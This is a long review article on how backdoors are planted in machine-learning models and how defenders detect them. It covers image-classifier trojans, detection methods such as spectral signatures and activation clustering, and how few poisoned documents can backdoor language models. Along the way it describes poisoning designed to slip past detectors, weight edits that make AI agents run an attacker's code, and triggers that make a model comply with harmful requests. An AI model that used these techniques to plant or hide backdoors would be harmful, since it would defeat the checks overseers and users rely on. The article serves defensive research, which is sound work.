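# What Backdoor Detection Methods Assume: Access to Poisoned Data and Realistic Threat Models

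## What a backdoor is and what a defender can be assumed to have

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model and that appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose. On all other input the model behaves normally, so its owner can test it at length, find nothing wrong and deploy it.

In the standard example of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained an image classifier to tell US stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart. To the training images they added copies of stop signs with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom, and they labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The classifier scored 89.3% on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered copies. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs.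 The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues consider a user who pays an outside firm to train a model and accepts it if it does well enough on held-out images. Those images have no yellow squares on them, so the backdoor doesn't affect the results. A user who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it has the same problem. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on plain signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points on the same comparison.

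### Triggers, payloads and poisoned examples

The yellow square is the trigger, the input feature that activates the backdoor. The answer "speed limit" is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger activates.

Both the trigger and the payload can be subtle. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in language models, including one that makes the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse if the prompt contains the word "pls". Other triggers are the phrase "the year is 2027" and a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. In one case the trigger is a mention of a famous person, and the payload is hostile text about that person. Such a prompt contains no odd string, and a user with no ill intent can set off the backdoor by asking an ordinary question.

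Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. For classifiers, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

where x is a fresh test input, y its true label, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the trained model and t the label that the attacker wants. The condition y ≠ t leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway, since a perfectly honest model would label those t as well.

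The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. If an attacker alters 100 images in a training set of 50,000, the poisoning rate is 0.2%.

In dirty-label poisoning, as in the stop-sign attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and also changes its label. The wrong labels are evidence of the attack. Turner and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and ranked all the images by how badly their labels fitted the classifier's predictions. Someone who inspected the top 300 or so would find about 20 of the poisoned images, plainly mislabelled. This would expose the attack but leave about 80 poisoned images in the set.

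In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples whose labels are already correct, so an inspector sees a bird labelled "bird". This hardly works on its own, because a model that can recognise the bird doesn't need the trigger to predict the label. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues got above 50% attack success for only one class. They then made the images harder to recognise, with small distortions or by blending them slightly towards another class, so that the trigger became the easiest clue to the label. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks still generally need a higher poisoning rate and reach a lower ASR than attacks that change labels.

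### Where a backdoor gets in

An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's training data, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its architecture (the layers and the connections between them), according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025).

An attacker can insert a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without any training. Microsoft researchers built a backdoor called Lazarus by changing fewer than ten neurons that were almost never active, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In one demonstration, a change of date could make an AI agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. The attacker must be able to alter the stored model file, for instance through a compromised account or storage system. Searching the training data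 would not reveal the backdoor, because the attacker never changed that data.

Architectural backdoors are built into a network's structure and don't depend on learned weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection from the input image directly to a late layer of a classifier. Fixed arithmetic on that connection gives roughly zero for most images and a very large number when a small checkerboard appears, which overrides the rest of the network's computation. The researchers took three models, one backdoored with poisoned data, one with hand-edited weights and one with the added connection, then wiped all the weights and retrained each model from scratch on a set of face images. This removed the data and weight backdoors, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance whenever the checkerboard was present.

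Researchers disagree about how much a buyer should worry about this. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) set architectural backdoors aside on the grounds that a buyer can compare the network's definition with a well-known published design. Childress and colleagues are more concerned. They cite a user study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted piece of network, and they note that a compromised compiler can add one after everybody has read the source code. Both points can hold, because the comparison is easy for someone who has the published design and checks the file that will actually run, but an addition is much harder to spot in an unfamiliar network.

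### Three detection tasks

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) separates the three tasks called "backdoor detection" by when the defender acts.

Before or during training, the defender has a dataset and looks for poisoned examples to remove, then trains on the rest. After training, the defender has a finished model and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. If it does, the usual advice is to discard it and get another from a more trustworthy source. Once the model is in use, the defender checks inputs as they arrive and tries to flag any with a trigger, which may also reveal who is sending them.

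Success at one defensive task does not imply success at another. A filter that removes most of the poisoned examples from a dataset may leave enough to install a backdoor. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, needed only ten poisoned examples to make a language model reliably write code that attackers could exploit. A detector can correctly flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger. A monitor on incoming inputs cannot detect a backdoor until someone uses it.

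### Reading a detector's score

Most detectors give each item (an example, a model or an input) a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold the defender picks. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that are flagged. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0.

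Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean models scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in eleven of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the ROC-AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector catches all three backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses the backdoored model that scored 0.4.

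Reese and colleagues adopted ROC-AUC after trouble with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a detector for being confident and wrong. Teams in their programme had spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so those adjustments no longer helped.

Neither number reflects how rare backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches 90 of the 100 poisoned images in a set of 50,000, with a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags 499 clean images, so about five in six alarms are false. A person can look through all 589 flagged images. A false alarm about a whole model does more harm, because the owner may discard something that took months to build. About half of the models that Reese and colleagues built for their tests had trojans, a far higher share than an ordinary buyer would expect to encounter.

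False alarms about models also have causes that adjusting the threshold can't fix. A badly trained model may confuse two classes so consistently that it looks backdoored. Clean models also have adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a trained model, and these can look just like triggers to an outside observer.

### What the defender has to work with

A threat model specifies what the attacker and the defender know, can access and can change. Published methods assume the defender has some combination of the following.

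- The training set. If the attacker poisoned the data, the evidence is in here, though nothing marks it.
- Clean data, meaning examples that the defender trusts to be free of triggers. Xiang and colleagues consider this a modest thing to ask: to check a dog-breed classifier, a user can take a different dog-breed database from the one its makers used. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of backdoor defences, object to a stronger version in which the defender holds clean examples from the actual training set.
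- Triggered examples, inputs that contain the real trigger. Abad and colleagues call this a significant assumption, since a defender would need samples of every attack worth preparing for.
- The weights of the suspect model.
- A reference model, that is, a trusted and unpoisoned relative of the suspect model, such as the base version from which someone fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular use).
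- A collection of models already labelled clean or backdoored, from which to train a detector. Xiang and colleagues call such labels unrealistic in practice. They are also expensive, because somebody has to train all those models.
- Knowledge of the payload. Hughes and colleagues grant their defender this much, on the reasoning that people who audit a model know which behaviour they are afraid of.
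- Knowledge of the trigger's form, for example that it is a small patch or a short string of words. This can slip in unannounced. Xiang and colleagues assume nothing about the shape or position of the trigger, but they design their method for patterns too faint for a person to see and leave visible objects to other work.

Papers often reduce a defender's access to three labels. A white-box defender has full access to the model, the training process and the data; a black-box defender can only send inputs and read outputs; grey-box covers everything in between. The grey-box label is too broad to be much use. It covers both a person who has the weights but no training data and a firm that has the data but trains its model through a closed online service and never sees the weights, and hardly any method would work for both.

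The table gives the usual position of five kinds of defender. Individual contracts and incidents will differ.

| | Company training on scraped or bought data | User who downloads open weights | Customer of a closed service | Outside auditor | Laboratory that suspects an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Yes | Rarely | No | Only if the developer shares it | Yes, unless the insider has deleted the poisoned part |
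| Clean data | Yes, after checking a sample | Yes, for the user's own task | Yes, for the customer's own task | Yes | Yes |
| Triggered examples | Unmarked, if the data is poisoned | Only if one arrives in use | Only if one arrives in use | Rarely | Only if the insider left some behind |
| Weights | Yes, if it trains in-house | Yes | No | If public, or if the developer agrees | Yes |
| Reference model | Only if it began from a trusted base | If the original is public and trusted | No | Rarely | Perhaps an earlier saved version |
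| Labelled models | Only by building them | Seldom affordable | No | Only by building them | Only by building them |
| Knowledge of the payload | General worries | General worries | General worries | Often a specific concern | Often a specific suspicion |
| Knowledge of the trigger's form | No | No | No | No | Rarely |

A method that searches the training set suits the company in the first column. The company's risk comes from data that outsiders can change. Reese and colleagues describe how parts of large public datasets are hosted on web domains that sometimes expire, so anyone who buys an expired domain can change what the next user downloads. The company has the downloaded files on its own disks and can search them.

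The same method doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model. Paxton-Fear's backdoor took about an hour and less than $100 to plant, and a person who downloaded that model would get the weights without the ten examples. Xiang and colleagues also describe a phone-app user who never had the training data and an old system whose data is lost. IARPA, the US agency behind TrojAI, concentrated on finished models because organisations often can't see how the models they acquire were trained.

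Some detection tools need access to the model's weights. Microsoft has a scanner for language models that needs the model files but no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026). Someone who has downloaded a model can run the scanner, but a customer who pays to send prompts to somebody else's model has to rely on the provider to run it.

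Hughes and colleagues start from the two hard cases, the auditor and the laboratory. In their examples, an employee of a leading AI company checks a model for behaviour that would defeat its safety controls, and an outside auditor looks for secret loyalty to a particular person. In both, the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and there may be no clean version of the model to compare with the suspect one. Hughes and colleagues therefore consider it unrealistic to assume that the defender has trusted datasets, reference models or advance knowledge of the trigger.

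That seems too sweeping, at least for reference models. A laboratory that saves its models at intervals may well have a version from before the suspected tampering, and a downloader can sometimes fetch the original from its developer. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's researchers found that AI agents could spot odd changes in the weights unaided, but that reliably detecting an edit like Lazarus required comparison with the unmodified original. The original must be stored where the attacker can't change it, because an insider who can overwrite both the archive and the live model would leave the laboratory with two tampered files to compare.

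## Searching the training set for poisoned examples

Spectral signatures and activation clustering have been the standard tools for finding poisoned examples in a training set since 2018. Both rely on the fact that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. For example, a backdoored network may label a genuine speed-limit sign correctly because of its appearance, but give a stop sign the same label because of a yellow square added to it. This difference can show up in the network's internal activations.

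The defender trains a model on the whole suspect dataset, including the poisoned examples, and then runs every training example through it. For each example, the defender records the output of one of the later layers, a list of numbers called the example's representation. The defender uses this model only to obtain the representations, and trains a new model from scratch after removing the suspicious examples.

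### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, measure how far each example lies from its class average in the direction where the class varies most. They take the classes one at a time:

1. Average the representations R(x) of all examples that carry the label. Call the average R̂.
2. Subtract R̂ from each representation, which centres the class on zero.
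3. Find the top singular vector v, the direction (of length one) along which the centred representations are most spread out.
4. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², the square of its distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores, where ε is the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks the set could contain.

Suppose five images carry the label "bird", each representation has only two numbers, and image E is really a plane with a trigger on it. The average representation is (2, 3).

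| Image | Representation | Centred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4 |
| B | (3, 1) | (1, −2) | 4 |
| C | (2, 0) | (0, −3) | 9 |
| D | (2, 2) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| E (poisoned) | (2, 11) | (0, 8) | 64 |

The squares of the first centred numbers add up to 2, and those of the second add up to 82. The two numbers are uncorrelated, so v is (0, 1) and each image's score is the square of its second centred number. E's score is clearly the highest. With ε = 1, the rule is to remove 1.5 images, and a defender who rounds up to two also removes C, which is clean.

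On real data, the margin causes the rule to discard more clean examples. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. If a defender suspects up to 250 poisoned images, the rule removes 375 images from every class, 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one class of 5,000 images. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen runs in their main results, and retraining practically eliminated the backdoor in all sixteen. The method missed the most images when the backdoor was weakest. It missed 57 of 250 poisoned images when the attack success rate was 74% and 24 when it was 83%, but none when it was above 95%.

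Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method works. Let p be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be the largest variance of either group, clean or poisoned, in any direction. The scores separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/p. The guarantee therefore requires the averages to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 35σ apart with 0.5%. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the guarantee covers fewer cases as the attacker uses fewer examples.

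### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two groups and check whether one appears to be poisoned. They take the last hidden layer's output for each example, compress it to ten numbers, and run k-means, which places two centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearer one.

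K-means returns two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues try three ways of doing this.

- Retrain the model without one of the groups, then let it classify the images left out. Clean images mostly get the label they already carry. Poisoned ones mostly go back to the class that the attacker took them from. In a test with handwritten digits, where the attacker had labelled nines as zeros, the new model put 90% of the suspect group in its original class and only 1% among the zeros.
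- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, whereas poison usually ends up in a much smaller group.
- Compute a silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap.

Retraining was the most reliable method but also the slowest. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly, and it made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. In the reviews, the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. A list of the smaller group's most typical words included the signature along with "good" and "fun", so a person could identify the trigger from the list.

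Unlike earlier defences, activation clustering needs no trusted data. It does need a fair amount of poisoned data, and Chen and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 33% of a class. Both methods also require access to the contaminated training set, the ability to train on it, and class labels. Most importantly, the network's internal representations of poisoned examples must be distinguishable from those of clean ones.

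### A developer training on outside data

These requirements are easiest to justify for a developer who trains on data from elsewhere and still has the files. Chen and colleagues were concerned with data from crowdworkers, dishonest curators and records of customer behaviour. Poisoned data is still a concern, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Researchers also still use spectral signatures to search training sets. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for instance, applies them to datasets of program code.

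*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting. The attacker contributes some of the training images, may change the labels, targets a single class and has no influence over training. The defender has the full training set and chooses the model and how to train it, but doesn't know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. The defender also has a few clean, correctly labeled images, 30 per class by default.

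SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization) uses clean images to discount ordinary variation. For each suspect image, it finds the weighted average of clean representations from the same class that is closest to the suspect image's representation. It subtracts this average, leaving a remainder that the clean images don't account for. A large remainder may only mean that the image is unusual, so SCR looks for a shift shared by many remainders in a class. If a class's shared shift is much stronger than those of the other classes, SCR flags the images in that class that lie far along it.

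Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, SCR found on average 99.7% of the poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 2.0%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, it found 99.9% and 99.8%, with false positive rates of 0.4% and 0.2%. On every dataset, each of the eight other detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one attack. When Yang and colleagues ran SCR on the original, unpoisoned datasets, it flagged nothing.

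SCR also removes some clean data. In the run with a simple patch on 1% of CIFAR-10, it caught about 491 of 500 poisoned images, but its false positive rate of 1.02% amounts to about 505 clean images, so about half of what the developer threw away was harmless. This loss is tolerable for a dataset. After retraining, overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of a model trained on the clean original, and the average attack success rate fell below 1%.

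SCR depends on two conditions in this threat model, a single target class and a supply of clean images. The single target class matters because SCR recognises a poisoned class by comparing it with the rest. When Yang and colleagues dropped the comparison and filtered every class, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. They leave attacks with several targets to future work. For the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, SCR uses 3,000 clean images. Checking them by eye would not rule out clean-label poison, so they would have to come from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

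### When poisoned examples blend in

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found a way for an attacker to get around activation clustering without controlling the training process. Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do this in 2018. Latent separability is Qi, Xie and colleagues' name for the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in the network's representations. They first confirmed that it held for six published attacks. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in each attack.

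They then designed poisoned data that largely suppresses the separation, again without changing the training process. Four detectors that rely on that separation, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, removed few or none of the poisoned images, and the backdoor survived retraining.

The older methods sometimes failed even against attacks that were not designed to blend in. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, far fewer than Chen and colleagues had used, activation clustering removed all of them in one such attack and none in two others. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already reported that spectral signatures found no poisoned images in most tests, even when the poisoned class was known in advance.

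The blending is imperfect. Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between the groups when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned, and the difference became clearer as they added more poison. A better detector can exploit this difference. When Yang and colleagues tested SCR against one of these attacks on CIFAR-10, it found 98.6% of the poisoned images, but the attack was designed to evade older detectors. *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for collections of captioned images, describes an arms race in which attackers adapt their poison to each new detection criterion.

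### Backdoors that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Spectral signatures borrow from robust statistics, where proofs that a method finds corrupted points depend on knowing how the clean points are distributed. Nobody knows this distribution for photographs. Without it, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, a trigger is just another feature, and nothing in the data marks it as malicious.

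They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. This is a working backdoor, but every poisoned example is a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, which a careful collector might have gathered innocently.

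Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", so an attacker could use the ball as a trigger without touching the training set. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports triggers that work on unpoisoned models. Activation clustering couldn't distinguish sets with these triggers from sets without them, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the ones with triggers.

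Every detector must therefore assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Some detectors assume that poisoned and clean examples have separable representations, others that the trigger is small, and others that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples, but other researchers have formally proved that some backdoors are undetectable.

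#### The strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attacker's own goal: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as anything that is either present or absent in an input, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other examples in the training set have it too. "Output" here means how firmly the model prefers the example's label to the alternatives. The strength of the feature is what one more example adds:

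s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it helps a model a lot with that breed, whereas one more picture with grass in it changes little. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with equally many examples, when both are measured at the same point.

The argument for it is that a successful backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples. The model doesn't respond to the trigger if its training data has no poisoned examples, and it does if all of them are included, so the output has to climb steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to worry about it less. This is a good answer for someone who wants a model that is hard to manipulate, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether anybody tampered with the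 data, since the method might flag a natural feature such as tennis balls.

To measure feature strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small models per set-up, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then estimated how much including one training example raises or lowers the model's output on another, for every pair. Poisoned examples strongly raise the model's output on each other because they share the trigger, so the method looks for the group of examples with the largest total effect on one another. They prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is the strongest feature and the estimates are accurate enough. Finding the best group exactly takes too long, so they run many quick searches from random starting points and score each example by how often the searches select it.

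In eight set-ups, with between 1.5% and 10% of the data poisoned, these scores had an ROC-AUC between 0.74 and 0.96. The researchers removed the top-scoring tenth of the examples (a fifth in one set-up) and retrained. The new models classified 83% to 85% of images with the trigger correctly, close to their accuracy on clean images. With spectral signatures, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 13% to 86%, and with activation clustering from 11% to 83%. An older method called inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned examples don't improve performance on clean ones, did slightly better than the researchers' method in six set-ups and worse in the other two. The gap in those two was clearest with 10% clean-label poison, where the older method reached only 71%.

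The new assumption failed in one set-up. With 5% of the data poisoned, half of the dataset already contained so many triggered images that another one made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was about zero even though it worked very well. The trigger's estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an ROC-AUC of only 0.61. A backdoor has to be strong at some number of triggered images, but the defender may be measuring at a different number. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the ROC-AUC to 0.99. However, Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned images to diagnose the problem, and a real defender wouldn't have that list.

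### 250 documents among millions

All of these experiments use datasets small enough to fit on a laptop, and poisoned examples make up a noticeable share of the data. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where that share can be tiny. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poison a backdoor needs as models and datasets grow in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

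The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double the standard amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination.

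A hundred poisoned documents did not create a backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is, because a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to put the same few poisoned examples.

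The study covers only simple backdoors, and Anthropic, which took part in it, describes the planted behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a backdoor meant to make an AI agent issue a harmful command in certain circumstances. The backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%.

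This attack poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 600 times the share in the largest model of Souly and colleagues. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), the researchers measured its headline success rate of 92.7% by drawing 32 answers to each prompt and counting a success if any of them contained the command. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a chance of about 8% per answer would produce that figure.

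### Holding the data and searching it

Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to move first, and that the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. This is a real advantage, but it is hard to use at web scale. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the largest model's dataset would hold some 155 million documents. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 1.5 million clean documents along with, at best, the 250 poisoned ones. At one document a minute, one person would need about 13 working years to read them. The developer could instead delete everything flagged, since losing 1% of the text may be acceptable, but this would work only if the detector reliably caught the poison.

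There is little reason to expect the methods from image classification to work on web text, which doesn't come in labelled classes. If all of it were treated as a single class, the guarantee of Tran and colleagues would require the averages of clean and poisoned text to lie about 1,900 standard deviations apart. Their method also requires training a model on the contaminated data and then training again on what remains after filtering. For a large language model, this means pretraining twice. The 100,000 training runs of Khaddaj and colleagues would be infeasible. A filter such as TraceGuard avoids some of this training because it takes its measurements from existing models.

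Developers filter web text for quality, which may remove some poison by accident. Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, so their result doesn't show that gibberish would get past such filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text through crawling, extraction and filtering. Text planted in public comment sections can reach the training data, but text in automatically placed advertisements probably can't.

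Poisoned examples can be hard to find even in a small training set. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set with 5,040 honest examples and 100 poisoned ones, few enough for one person to read in about a week. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model reveal private training data, but they looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and both together, and also had a language model judge the quality of each example. Most of these configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

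An archive of the training data is much more useful once the defender knows something about the attack. A defender who has caught the model misbehaving and identified the trigger phrase can find every document containing it with a plain text search, even among 155 million documents. Searching may work less well for a defender who knows only the payload because, as Souly and colleagues note, another group has trained models to give a particular response that never appeared in the training text.

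## Two experiments on the value of seeing the contaminated data

Two experiments seem to point to different conclusions about how much a defender gains from seeing contaminated data. In one, researchers planted trojans in an image classifier and ran explanation software on pictures that contained the trigger. Most of the software failed to identify the trigger. In the other, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective. Three teams that could search the training data found the objective, and a fourth team without the data did not.

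### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests interpretability tools, which are software for working out what a neural network has learned. Most of these tools explain how the network handles examples from a dataset the user supplies. The explanations can only cover behaviour that those examples bring out, so such a tool can find a trojan only if the dataset already contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues add that a user who has such examples may learn as much by looking at them directly.

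Trojans suited the test because the researchers knew exactly what they had planted, whereas nobody can be sure that an explanation of an ordinary bug is right. The researchers chose triggers that people can see because they wanted to know whether the tools help people. They left out the faint patterns that worry security researchers most.

They fine-tuned a standard classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and planted twelve trojans of three types:

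- Four patch trojans, which respond to a small picture pasted onto the image. A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog". Attack success rates ranged from 92% to 98%.
- Four style trojans, which respond when software redraws the whole image in a texture such as jellybeans or elephant skin. These worked on 82% to 100% of images.
- Four natural-feature trojans, which respond to an object that was in the photograph all along. A picture with a fork in it becomes a "cicada". To plant these, the researchers only changed labels, and the trojans worked on 31% to 43% of images.

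Half of the patch and style trojans affect a single class. For example, a green star makes the network mistake a wallet for an orangutan. The poisoning rate was about 1 in 3,000 images for each patch or style trojan and 1 in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points.

### Heat maps of triggered images

Attribution tools, also called saliency tools, produce a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer. Casper and colleagues ran 16 of them on images with a patch trigger and measured how well each map matched the patch's true position. For comparison they used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the network. Most of the attribution tools struggled to beat it. The researchers describe the results slightly more favorably on the project's web page, where they write that some tools did better than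 the edge detector, "but not by much", and that occlusion stood out. Occlusion covers parts of the image in turn and records how the answer changes.

This result is poor even though the conditions were favorable. The patch covered 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, about a twelfth of the area, and a real defender would first have had to find an image that contained it.

The result is also narrow. The researchers scored the heat maps by computer and didn't test whether people could find the trigger by looking at the images. Someone who saw a dozen unrelated photographs with the same smiley on them, all classified as bullfrogs, would probably spot the trigger without a heat map. The experiment therefore shows that these tools make poor use of triggered images, but the images could still be useful.

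### Reconstructing triggers without triggered images

Feature synthesis tools work from the network instead of a dataset. They build an image that pushes the network towards a chosen output, in the hope that the image will resemble the trigger. Trigger inversion applies the same idea, and TABOR, one of the seven existing methods tested, is an inversion method.

Four of the others were feature visualisation methods, which generate images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. Another, adversarial patch, optimises a sticker until it fools the network wherever someone pastes it. The seventh, robust feature-level adversaries, also makes stickers, but by adjusting the inner workings of an image generator, so they look more like real objects.

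Casper and colleagues added two variants of this last method. One retrains the generator to produce many different stickers. The other, SNAFUE, searches for natural pictures that the network represents similarly to the synthetic stickers.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people to test whether the images helped them identify triggers. Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100, and another 100 people saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, participants viewed a method's ten best images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

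| Source of the images | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Variant with a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Best form of feature visualisation | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
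| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

A trojan's strength did not predict how easily people could identify it. The style trojans had some of the highest attack success rates, but people mostly did no better than guessing when identifying them. People recognised the natural-feature trojans most often, although these were the weakest. The survey design may explain part of this gap, because the answer options were words such as "fork" for natural features and pictures for the other types.

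Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more than attribution tools while using less information. The scores aren't directly comparable, because they scored attribution tools on locating a patch and synthesis tools on a multiple-choice quiz. The synthesis tools were also given the model's weights, ordinary photographs, the class that each trojan produces and, where it mattered, the class that it affects. A defender who didn't know which class a trojan produces would have to repeat the search for all 1,000 classes and look through 10,000 images, without a list of eight options that includes the answer.

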